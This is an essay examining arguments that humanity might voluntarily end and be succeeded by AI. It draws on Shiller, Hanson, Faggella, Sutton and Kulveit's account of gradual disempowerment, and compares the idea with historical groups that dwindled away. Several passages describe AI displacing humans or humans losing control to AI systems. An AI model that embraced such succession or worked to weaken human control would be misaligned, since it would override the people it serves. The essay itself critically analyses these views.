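Shiller rules out imposing the change on living people and does not ask anyone to die early. Humanity could end after one generation, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall below one person after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Halving each generation would take about 1.05 children per woman, more than the Parsis of Mumbai have now.

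He also accepts that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and says nobody should be barred from having human children. He leaves open whether humanity is obliged to replace itself or doing so would merely be "the good and decent thing".

Freedom to have children makes extinction unlikely. Suppose 99% of people chose to have none, while the other eighty million had three children per woman and their descendants did the same. There would be about eight billion people again after 13 generations, or roughly 390 years. Shiller's limits make his proposal far more humane, but they mean it would succeed only if practically everyone in every generation agreed with it.

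### Three objections Shiller considers

Some people think human imperfections make life better, because achievements mean more when they are hard. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be empty, but argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had the ideal amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that their later success will mean more. Designers could also give artificial beings whatever limitations were good for them, including death.

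A second objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space. His case here depends on a guess about engineering, and it would fail if improving people were nearly as easy as replacing them.

Other critics value humans because they add to the world's diversity, as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. He also suggests keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities, which is a large concession in an argument for extinction. These communities would be precarious, since very small ones can die out by chance.

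The endangered animals are the closest Shiller comes to a historical precedent. He cites no people, sect or language that ended peacefully. A gentle decline in numbers resembles what happened to the Shakers and the Parsis, but the comparison is only implied, and his argument doesn't depend on either group.

Shiller accepts that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises. They might deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could recognise one, hold that human value is irreplaceable, or deny that we owe much to future generations. Cohen's defence of existing valuable things fits the second objection. It would not settle the matter, because a large enough gain can outweigh Cohen's bias towards what exists, and Shiller promises an enormous one.

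### Hanson's wider idea of descent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts AI successors for different reasons and does not ask anyone to stop having children. In his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that AIs are very unlikely to kill everyone soon and that much of the fear of them is misplaced. He says evolution has made people wary of strange and powerful rivals, but also inclined to favour their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson considers future AIs our descendants, so he thinks treating them as rivals would be an evolutionary mistake.

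Hanson considers AIs humanity's descendants in a literal sense. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he counts something as a descendant if an earlier thing caused it and it shares that thing's tendency to produce more of its kind. DNA and culture both pass on such tendencies, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. By his definition, a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles forward has descendants, though the line soon ends, and a novelist whose book leads others to write similar novels has more valuable ones. AIs are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can, and Hanson expects their makers to give them a taste for laughter, friendship, law and liberty.

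Some of Hanson's readers objected that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, but Hanson is free to define his terms. Their better objection is that his definition gives nobody a reason to care. People love their children because of instinct, upbringing and shared life, and those feelings do not automatically extend to whatever else meets a technical definition. AIs that learned from human writing also seem more like the scholars who preserved Latin than like the languages that descended from it.

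Hanson's own standards also count against replacement. He writes that the descendants most worth supporting include those "who least hurt other descendants". AIs that took the land and energy human children needed would do badly by that standard.

He compares people who fear AI with people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might outnumber those who stayed. No space people exist yet, so he thinks it makes no sense to side against them. The analogy works as an argument against blocking AI merely because it might become impressive. It is less helpful to a parent whose child is already alive and may have to compete with AIs for work or power.

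### Generations that change their values

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, changed their values whether or not the ancestors approved, and eventually won most conflicts with them. He adds that ancestors have still made great sacrifices for their descendants. He expects AIs to follow the same pattern, and says that stopping them would require unprecedented power over descendants.

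Hanson's precedent is the ordinary succession of generations, and he names no people that came to an end. One of his readers goes further, commenting that "no culture lasts forever" because each eventually loses to another in a battle for people's minds. According to the notes to The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warned on Daniel Faggella's podcast that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one.

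A change of values between parents and children is a poor model for the end of a people. By Patten's test, nearly all the cultures Hanson has in mind survived their changes, because parents kept raising their children in those cultures.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed something important, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He questions whether AIs would be as familiar as Hanson expects. Training AIs to fit into the human economy does not ensure they will share human values, and laws that protect people may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

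Carlsmith then considers an argument people sometimes make, that the past should not control the future because we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad that nobody arranged for different beings to exist in its place. Even members of a race created to want as much suffering as possible would be glad of this. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our world and thought it over.

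If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, he would be pleased that later people abolished it, and preventing them would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this example, because he denies that reason did much to change values. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after long reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our successors. Carlsmith points out that this is a reason to want more control over the future, but he remains uneasy about exerting it, whether over future humans or AIs.

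The Greeks are the only past people who matter to this exchange, as an example of changing values. Greek parents kept teaching their children Greek, so we can learn little from their case about whether a people can end without anyone being wronged.

### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training AI systems through rewards), puts more weight on inevitability. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that AIs may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist.

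Even if succession were certain, it might still be bad, and its timing could still matter. If resistance could delay it by five hundred years, about sixteen generations of people would have a strong interest in resisting. The same objection applies to Tolstoy's remark that the human race must end someday.

Faggella, a market researcher who studies AI, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to determine the future. Sigal Samuel heard him argue for this in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium he had organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she reports that he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. Faggella asks, if AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than humans can imagine, shouldn't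 we let it? He dismisses the hope of keeping humans in charge forever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

The image of passing a torch to AIs fits only if they would be conscious, because otherwise consciousness would not be passed on. Shiller assumes without argument that conscious AIs are possible, and he admits that it is reasonable to doubt whether anyone could tell if an AI was conscious.

Some of Faggella's supporters read him more mildly. One describes the worthy successor as a question about what kind of process should govern the future, without assuming that AIs will replace humanity. That is a useful question, but some people at the symposium Samuel describes went well beyond it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live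 on. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI, and said that only a select group would make it through. He therefore expected most people to be left behind, which is far from Shiller's rule against forcing anyone.

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore summarises a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls technologists with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Teslo thinks they are a small minority even in San Francisco, but quotes Elon Musk as saying that superintelligence spreading to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is not needed after that.

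### Can a measure of value replace the thing?

One critic of successionism, writing in 2026, imagines a walker enjoying a forest. A stranger offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that have more of any quality the walker names, such as greenness or birdsong. The critic thinks the walker can reasonably refuse, because no list of qualities captures everything good about the forest. Love and happiness are harder to define than forests, so maximising a definition of them would probably destroy something valuable that the definition left out.

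The critic also attacks the view that complexity is what really matters. By one standard mathematical definition, the most complex string of symbols is a random one, so a universe that maximised complexity would be full of noise. Faggella avoids this difficulty by coining his own term for what matters, "potentia", but coining a term does not settle what should be preserved.

Readers of the essay replied that plastic plants make the case too easy. One described a better forest, with living trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, fireflies for light and no ticks. He pointed out that repeated logging and a fungus that killed nearly all the chestnuts have left most American forests poorer than they were five centuries ago. It is hard to object to improving them. But he would not replace every forest on Earth with his ideal one, because he values variety. People who treated humanity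 the same way might welcome artificial minds and would still keep the human ones.

In another exchange, a reader challenged the critic's view that people may defend their own place in the world without proving that they deserve it. The reader argued that AI developers and the AIs themselves could claim the same right to pursue their goals. This is a fair objection to an unqualified right to pursue whatever one wants, but it does not refute the more modest claim that people who already exist may refuse to give up their place to beings who do not exist yet.

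People also disagree about who "we" are. One reader felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since he expected neither to share his values. He wanted to go on living but did not care about having descendants. Nobody can argue him into caring about them, but most people who have grandchildren would not see the future as he does.

The criticism of abstract measures is more effective against Faggella than against Shiller, who appeals to ordinary well-being in familiar terms. Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is also less effective against Shiller, who could agree and reply that artificial beings would be valuable to themselves too. Samuel also grants that humans have always changed, since farming altered even the shape of their jaws, and she wants a new humanism to help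 people decide which changes to accept.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that people should prevent their extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça would create artificial successors only as insurance in case humanity is lost. However, an artificial mind with these qualities would have the same kind of value, so the qualities alone can't explain why the human species in particular must continue.

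### Why the idea appeals

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, has tried to explain why it spreads. He argues that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but also want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass them at work they love. Successionism eases these feelings by casting them as heroes on the right side of history and promising a good future. Kulveit says it also draws on older ideas, such as contempt for human weakness and the belief that history has a fixed direction.

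A reader pointed out that one can explain away almost any belief this way. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that people enjoy fearing AI because it makes them feel they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find impressive reasons for nearly any answer, and that hardly any philosophers endorse successionism. His account may well be right about some engineers, but it does not answer Shiller's argument, because what makes the premises attractive does not affect whether they are true.

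The historical endings Kulveit cites are violent. He notes that genocidal movements have claimed to know where history was heading, and says this should make people suspicious of anyone else who makes that claim. Like Kaczmarek and Beard, he also argues that extinction would betray the generations who suffered to bring us here.

### Would anyone have chosen a slow handover?

Shiller imagines people who understand what they are giving up and decide to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a different route, in which humans could lose control without any AI rebelling or anyone wanting it to happen. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. As AIs take over these roles, institutions will have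 less reason to meet human needs, and voting and spending will give people less control over them. Anyone who holds back risks losing to competitors who replace people with AIs.

Suppose each of ten countries can let AI run its government. A country that does so gains 3, but every country, itself included, loses 1 because humans have less control. Each country is therefore 2 better off handing over, whatever the others do. But if all ten hand over, each gains 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off than if none had. The families who lost a language that most of them wanted to keep were in a similar position.

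The example leaves out treaties and laws, which could change the incentives as Quebec's language laws did for French. It also assumes that lost control outweighs the benefits, which a successionist would dispute. One defender of successionism correctly notes that humans could lose control gradually without anyone violating their property rights, but even people who keep all their property can end up with a future they would have voted against.

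Some of the people closest to the technology already talk as though there is no choice left. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer something other than permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that handover is extremely unpopular with the public and doubts that Anthropic's chief executive has really rejected it.

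If people handed over to AI only because they had no alternative, they would not be making the free choice that the argument from precedent needs. Such a handover could also undermine Shiller's proposal. He wants people to remain free to have human children and nobody to force them out, but people who had already lost control could not enforce either condition. They would have to rely on the AIs to respect both, and Hanson expects descendants to win most conflicts with their ancestors.

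## Why the end of one group differs from the end of humanity

Every group in this history that has ended peacefully or is now dwindling has done so in a world full of other people. The last row of the table describes the ending Shiller proposes for humanity.

| Case | Who chose | Under what pressure | Who was left | What carried on | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakers | Adults who left or never joined; later, three eldresses | Little | Other Americans, and a few Shakers in Maine | Buildings, songs, records | Yes, with converts |
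| Parsis of India | Couples, each for themselves | Housing costs; exclusion of women who marry out | Other Zoroastrians, and children the community does not count | The religion and the charities | Only with far more births |
| Jews of Kaifeng | Families, over centuries | Poverty and floods | Descendants, and Jews elsewhere | Surnames and a memory of descent | In part |
| Etruscans | Families, after Rome had won | Conquest | Descendants who spoke Latin | Much of their ancestry | No |
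| Neanderthals | Nobody knows | Perhaps hunger, disease or violence | Modern humans | A little of their DNA | No |
| Gaelic in East Sutherland | Parents | Contempt for fisherfolk; the need for work | The speakers' own children | Gaelic elsewhere, and Dorian's records | Yes, with teachers |
| Ubykh | Parents in Turkey | Expulsion by Russia | Their descendants | Recordings | In part |
| St Kilda | Twenty of the 36 islanders, by petition | Hard winters; young men leaving | The islanders themselves, on the mainland | Their Gaelic and their memories | Yes, while they lived |
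| Humanity (proposed) | Everyone able to have children | None, in the proposal | Nobody, or a token few | Whatever AI systems kept up | For about fifty years after the last birth |

The historical cases have almost nothing in common except that other people remained after each group ended. Anyone who uses them as precedents for the end of humanity has to show that this does not matter.

### Survivors

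Other people nursed the last members of some of these groups, recorded their songs and occasionally revived their languages. The last members often counted on this help. Marie Smith Jones helped to compile an Eyak dictionary and June Carpenter spent years cataloguing Shaker papers, work that would have made little sense without future readers.

Mogensen points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them, and he asks why that matters. Scheffler (2012) offers one answer in *The Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. If they include people we love or members of our communities, we can imagine ourselves at home in their world, and the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

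The last member of a group loses one kind of tie to other people but usually keeps others, while the last human being would have none. When Cristina Calderón had nobody left to speak Yaghan with, she still had children, grandchildren and neighbours who called themselves Yaghan.

A successionist can reply that AI systems would remember humanity, and might do it better than people have remembered lost groups. The Romans let Etruscan literature disappear, but AI systems with a well-kept archive could preserve every recording of Ubykh and produce new sentences in it, which would be valuable. But Jones wanted later generations to speak Eyak, not just store it, so it matters what the AI systems would be like.

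### Somewhere to go

Members of a small group can usually leave it. The St Kildans found houses and forestry jobs in Morvern, and a Shaker who fell in love could marry and farm nearby. The outside world also allows assimilation to make people better off, since they give up one society and gain another. If all of humanity is ending, nobody can gain in this way.

For the first few decades, having no exit may not matter to people who are comfortable in a shrinking world. The old sisters at Canterbury, for example, stayed to the end. But a shrinking group eventually needs help from younger people. When the St Kildans had too few young men to tend the sheep, they asked the government for help. If births had stopped everywhere in 2026, everyone alive by 2107 would be at least eighty, and they could ask only machines for help.

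People might also leave by becoming machines. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an upload, a mind moved from a brain to a computer with its memories, skills, values and consciousness intact. If that worked, the last humans would have somewhere to go. But a St Kildan who moved to Morvern was plainly the same person when he arrived, and it is less clear that an upload would be. Asking the upload would not settle this, because even a mere copy would remember the old life and would probably answer yes.

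### How many people would have to agree

A group can end even if some of its members want it to continue, and those members can still have children and raise them among other people. Humanity cannot end while enough people keep having children.

Suppose 99% of eight billion people have no children, and the remaining eighty million double their numbers every 25 years. To get back to eight billion, they must multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.64 doublings (log₂ 100), or 166 years. Starting with a tenth as many holdouts adds only 83 years. If just one person in 100,000 held out, those 80,000 people would have eight billion descendants in about 415 years.

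Doubling every 25 years takes nearly five children per woman if generations are thirty years apart. The Amish, Protestants who live in largely separate farming communities in North America, have grown faster than that. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who write on human evolution, trace them to about 200 founders in the eighteenth century. They count about 5,000 descendants in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, with more than six children per family. If both counts are right, the Amish doubled about every 16 years. Six children per family would normally give somewhat slower growth, so the 1920 count may be too low. Even so, a doubling time of 25 years looks cautious.

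At six children per woman, the Amish community would stop growing only if about 65% of its young people left. Between 10% and 15% have left in recent years, and 18% to 24% did in the past.

Other groups with large families have been less successful at keeping their children in the faith. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that high birth rates would make fundamentalists a growing share of the population. Since then, evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons in the United States have had fewer children, and more of those children have left the faith. In Europe, religious families had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population rose. The Amish may also struggle to sustain their growth as farmland becomes more expensive.

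This record shows that any particular community may fail to regrow the population. It is weaker evidence that all of them would fail, because most people who left these communities joined a society that was still having children, while in the imagined world they would join one that was dying out. But a world run by AI might offer young people so much comfort that far more of them would leave their communities than leave Amish farms today.

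Robin Hanson, who welcomes AIs as descendants, expects the human population to fall and then recover, unless AI changes the outcome first. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with him, he predicts that innovation will stop and that the descendants of groups like the Amish will take centuries to repopulate the earth. He thinks only very insular groups can do this, because the children of other groups join the mainstream. The essay reasonably doubts that anyone can forecast so far ahead. But that uncertainty is also a problem for people who support voluntary extinction, because it would require every such group to disappear or change its mind.

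The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Les Knight founded in the United States in 1991, has tried to persuade everyone to stop having children for the sake of the environment, but the world's population has grown by well over two billion since then.

Nobody needs permission to remain childless. If all eight billion people separately preferred it, humanity would end, no collective agreement would be needed, and no one's consent would be missing. A few dissenters would not necessarily change this. If a handful of people scattered across the world wanted children but could not find partners, their neighbours would not wrong them by declining to help, just as the departing St Kildans did not wrong those who wanted to stay. But the Amish began with about 200 people. If 200 holdouts can repopulate the world, humanity would end this way only if fewer than one person in forty million held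 out.

The decision to end humanity would also have to last. If births stopped at once, everyone would have to keep to the decision for about fifty years, until the youngest girl was too old to have children. A gradual decline over a thousand years would need the agreement of more than thirty generations in turn. Even the token communities that Shiller would allow could undo the decision. Ten thousand people who doubled every 25 years would number eight billion in about 490 years, so somebody would have to limit their families or their land, and limiting families would break Shiller's rule against barring anyone from having children.

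### Changing one's mind

Most of the groups in the table could recover, at least in part, after they seemed finished. Learners revived Manx, and Sabbathday Lake has novices again. This matters morally because people who choose to end something may be mistaken about its value, and if other people survive, they can correct the mistake.

Humanity could reverse its decision only while some women could still have children. After that, a reversal would depend on AI systems, which might store eggs, sperm or embryos and raise new humans from them. This would be a safeguard if it worked, but humans would no longer be making the decision. The first children would also grow up without human parents. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagines generations of humans who each start from scratch, with no idea that earlier ones existed. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then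 be lost, even though the species survived. AI systems could teach the new children history, so they would not have to start from scratch. Their position would be similar to that of the first children to learn a revived language, but they would also have to learn how to be parents and friends.

### What people now alive would lose

Scheffler's larger argument is about how knowing that nobody will follow them affects the living. He first asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this, though they would not be there to see it. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences. Few would weigh the good and bad consequences to decide whether to mind, even though the asteroid would end torture as well as love.

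The asteroid kills people's friends and children, so Scheffler turns to a case without early deaths. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a full life, much as in Shiller's proposal, but people become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler finds something like this plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went.

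The prospect of humanity's end would undermine different activities for different reasons. A cancer researcher works towards a cure that may be decades away and would mostly help people not yet born. A novelist writes with readers in mind, and someone who keeps up a tradition is trying to hand it on. Scheffler suspects that even reading or a good meal might give less pleasure, because our idea of a good life may assume that the life is part of a chain of generations. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain and probably for friendship. Playing a game such as Monopoly would also have as much point as it did before.

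He concludes that, in some respects, people depend more on the existence of future strangers than on their own survival. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and no world leader treats this as a crisis. Universal infertility would cause a crisis, even though it would shorten nobody's life.

Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them believe it has one. Most people would not think the two offers equally good. They seem to assume that the value of their work depends on people really existing later, though Scheffler accepts that they might be wrong.

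Scheffler admits that all of this is conjecture, and the historical cases cannot test it. The sisters at Canterbury went on sewing and baking for decades after they closed the covenant, but they believed in God and sold their bread to outsiders who were still having children. Scheffler is mainly describing people who don't expect a life after death, so his argument doesn't apply to Augustine's wish for universal celibacy. Plenty Coups's remark that "nothing happened" after the buffalo went away sounds more like the world of the novel, yet he spent his later years defending land for Crow who would live after him.

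A successionist could also object that nobody chose the infertility in the novel, and that people who freely gave up having children might not mind the result. Some wouldn't, but people can want humanity to continue without wanting to be parents. A childless cancer researcher counts on other people to have children who will benefit from her work. If everyone counted on others to have children, a whole generation could choose childlessness and be appalled at the outcome, like the townspeople who lost a language most of them hoped to keep.

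Scheffler's argument counts only against humanity ending soon, because a cure that helps people for ten thousand years is still worth finding. That makes the slowest version of Shiller's plan easier to defend. If each generation were half the size of the one before, most people would have successors for centuries, and only about 1,900 people would live in the last ten generations. A slow decline would therefore spare nearly everyone the despair described in the novel, but people would have to keep agreeing to it for a thousand years. A quick ending would need agreement for only fifty years, but it would put everyone then alive in the position of the novel's characters.

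### Humanity's own value

Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that some philosophers think humanity's survival matters for reasons beyond the welfare of future people. Frick defends one such view, that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. He contrasts this with the idea that we should keep humanity going in order to produce more happy lives. He points to humans' capacity for complex language and rational thought, their response to moral reasons, their art and science, and their sense of history.

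Most people would rather have trillions of happy people live over millions of years than have them all live at once and then die out. If only the total number of happy people mattered, neither would be better. Frick's view can explain the preference, because cherishing something involves wanting it to last and need not involve wanting more copies of it.

Finneron-Burns objects that people die, so preserving humanity is less like preserving the Great Sphinx, which doesn't require building another, than like preserving a forest, which can't last long without new trees. Valuing humanity must therefore mean creating some new humans, though it is unclear how many. Frick can accept this, since humanity may need enough people to flourish but not as many as possible.

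Flourishing matters to Frick because he does not think humanity should survive under just any conditions. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton makes a similar point against views that count total happiness. He argues that a dystopia with enough people might contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the utopia would be far worse. By Frick's standard, the survival of a few thousand people on a reserve with capped births might not be enough.

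His argument also helps explain why the end of humanity would be a different kind of loss from the end of one people. When the Etruscans disappeared, their songs and rites were lost, but other people went on singing, arguing and writing history. Human extinction would end these activities, unless something else could carry them on.

### Why it might still wrong nobody

Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity ends. He accepts that living people may reasonably want successors. If he is right, a generation that truly did not want any would have no further, impersonal reason to produce them. Frick would answer that a valuable thing is normally worth keeping for longer, which seems as true of humanity as of a forest. But this reply concerns the loss of something valuable and does not show that the childless generation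 would wrong anyone.

Finneron-Burns's contractualism supports the same conclusion. Only people who exist at some time can object to the principle behind a choice, and they could cite the serious harms Scheffler describes, despair and the collapse of their life's work. But replacing the principle that anyone may decline to have children would mean requiring some people to become parents against their will, and their objection would be stronger than the cancer researcher's. So on this view, extinction through free choices would wrong nobody, even if it made many people miserable.

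This defence applies better to couples than to organisers. A government or company that made children unaffordable, or gave the farmland to machines, would be acting on a different principle, which anyone who wanted a family could reasonably reject.

### What AI successors would have to be like

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity could continue without humans. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new moral agents that people create. On either definition, suitable AI systems would be humanity's next stage. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that a future of intelligent machines without people would be no better than extinction.

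She has to explain why bodies matter to her definition. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that it may make no difference to the universe who writes the music, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Quebeckers want French speakers among their own descendants for much the same reason. This is a good reason for people who feel that kinship, but it would not persuade a reader who felt no closer to distant humans than to AIs.

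In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival. AI systems would have one advantage over that species, since people would have made them and trained them on human writing.

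Whether AI successors could continue a human project depends on the project and on what the successors could do and feel. Some projects need only ability, so an AI system could finish a dictionary or prove a theorem whether or not it was conscious. Others, such as curing cancer, would lose their point if nobody had a body that could get the disease, however able the successors were.

A novel needs readers who enjoy it, and a grandmother who hopes to be remembered fondly needs someone capable of fondness. On Scheffler's account, to value something is to believe it valuable, be open to feelings about it, experience those feelings as deserved, and treat it as a source of reasons for action. An AI system could act as though Shaker hymns were worth preserving and still not value them in this sense, if it felt nothing when the last recording was lost. If feelings require consciousness, a successor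 must be conscious to value anything.

Even conscious successors might value the wrong things by our standards. Scheffler says most people hope later generations will share their most important values, but also want humans to survive even though they know those values will change. People may be less tolerant of such changes in machines. They would have more reason to accept them if the AI systems had grown up among humans, cared about particular people and learned their traditions from them, as an outsider's child raised on St Kilda might have. Tolstoy's condition that love must continue would require at least this much.

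Frick's concern is the easiest for AI to satisfy, because language, art, moral judgement and a sense of history are not obviously tied to one species. The concerns over exit and consent are about how people would be treated during the change, so forcing a family to remain childless would be wrong however good the successors were.

If the last humans left the world to machines they wrongly believed were conscious, nobody would be there to discover the mistake. Past mistakes about a language or a sect were different because other people were still there to notice them. When UNESCO wrongly declared Manx extinct, for example, schoolchildren wrote in to complain.
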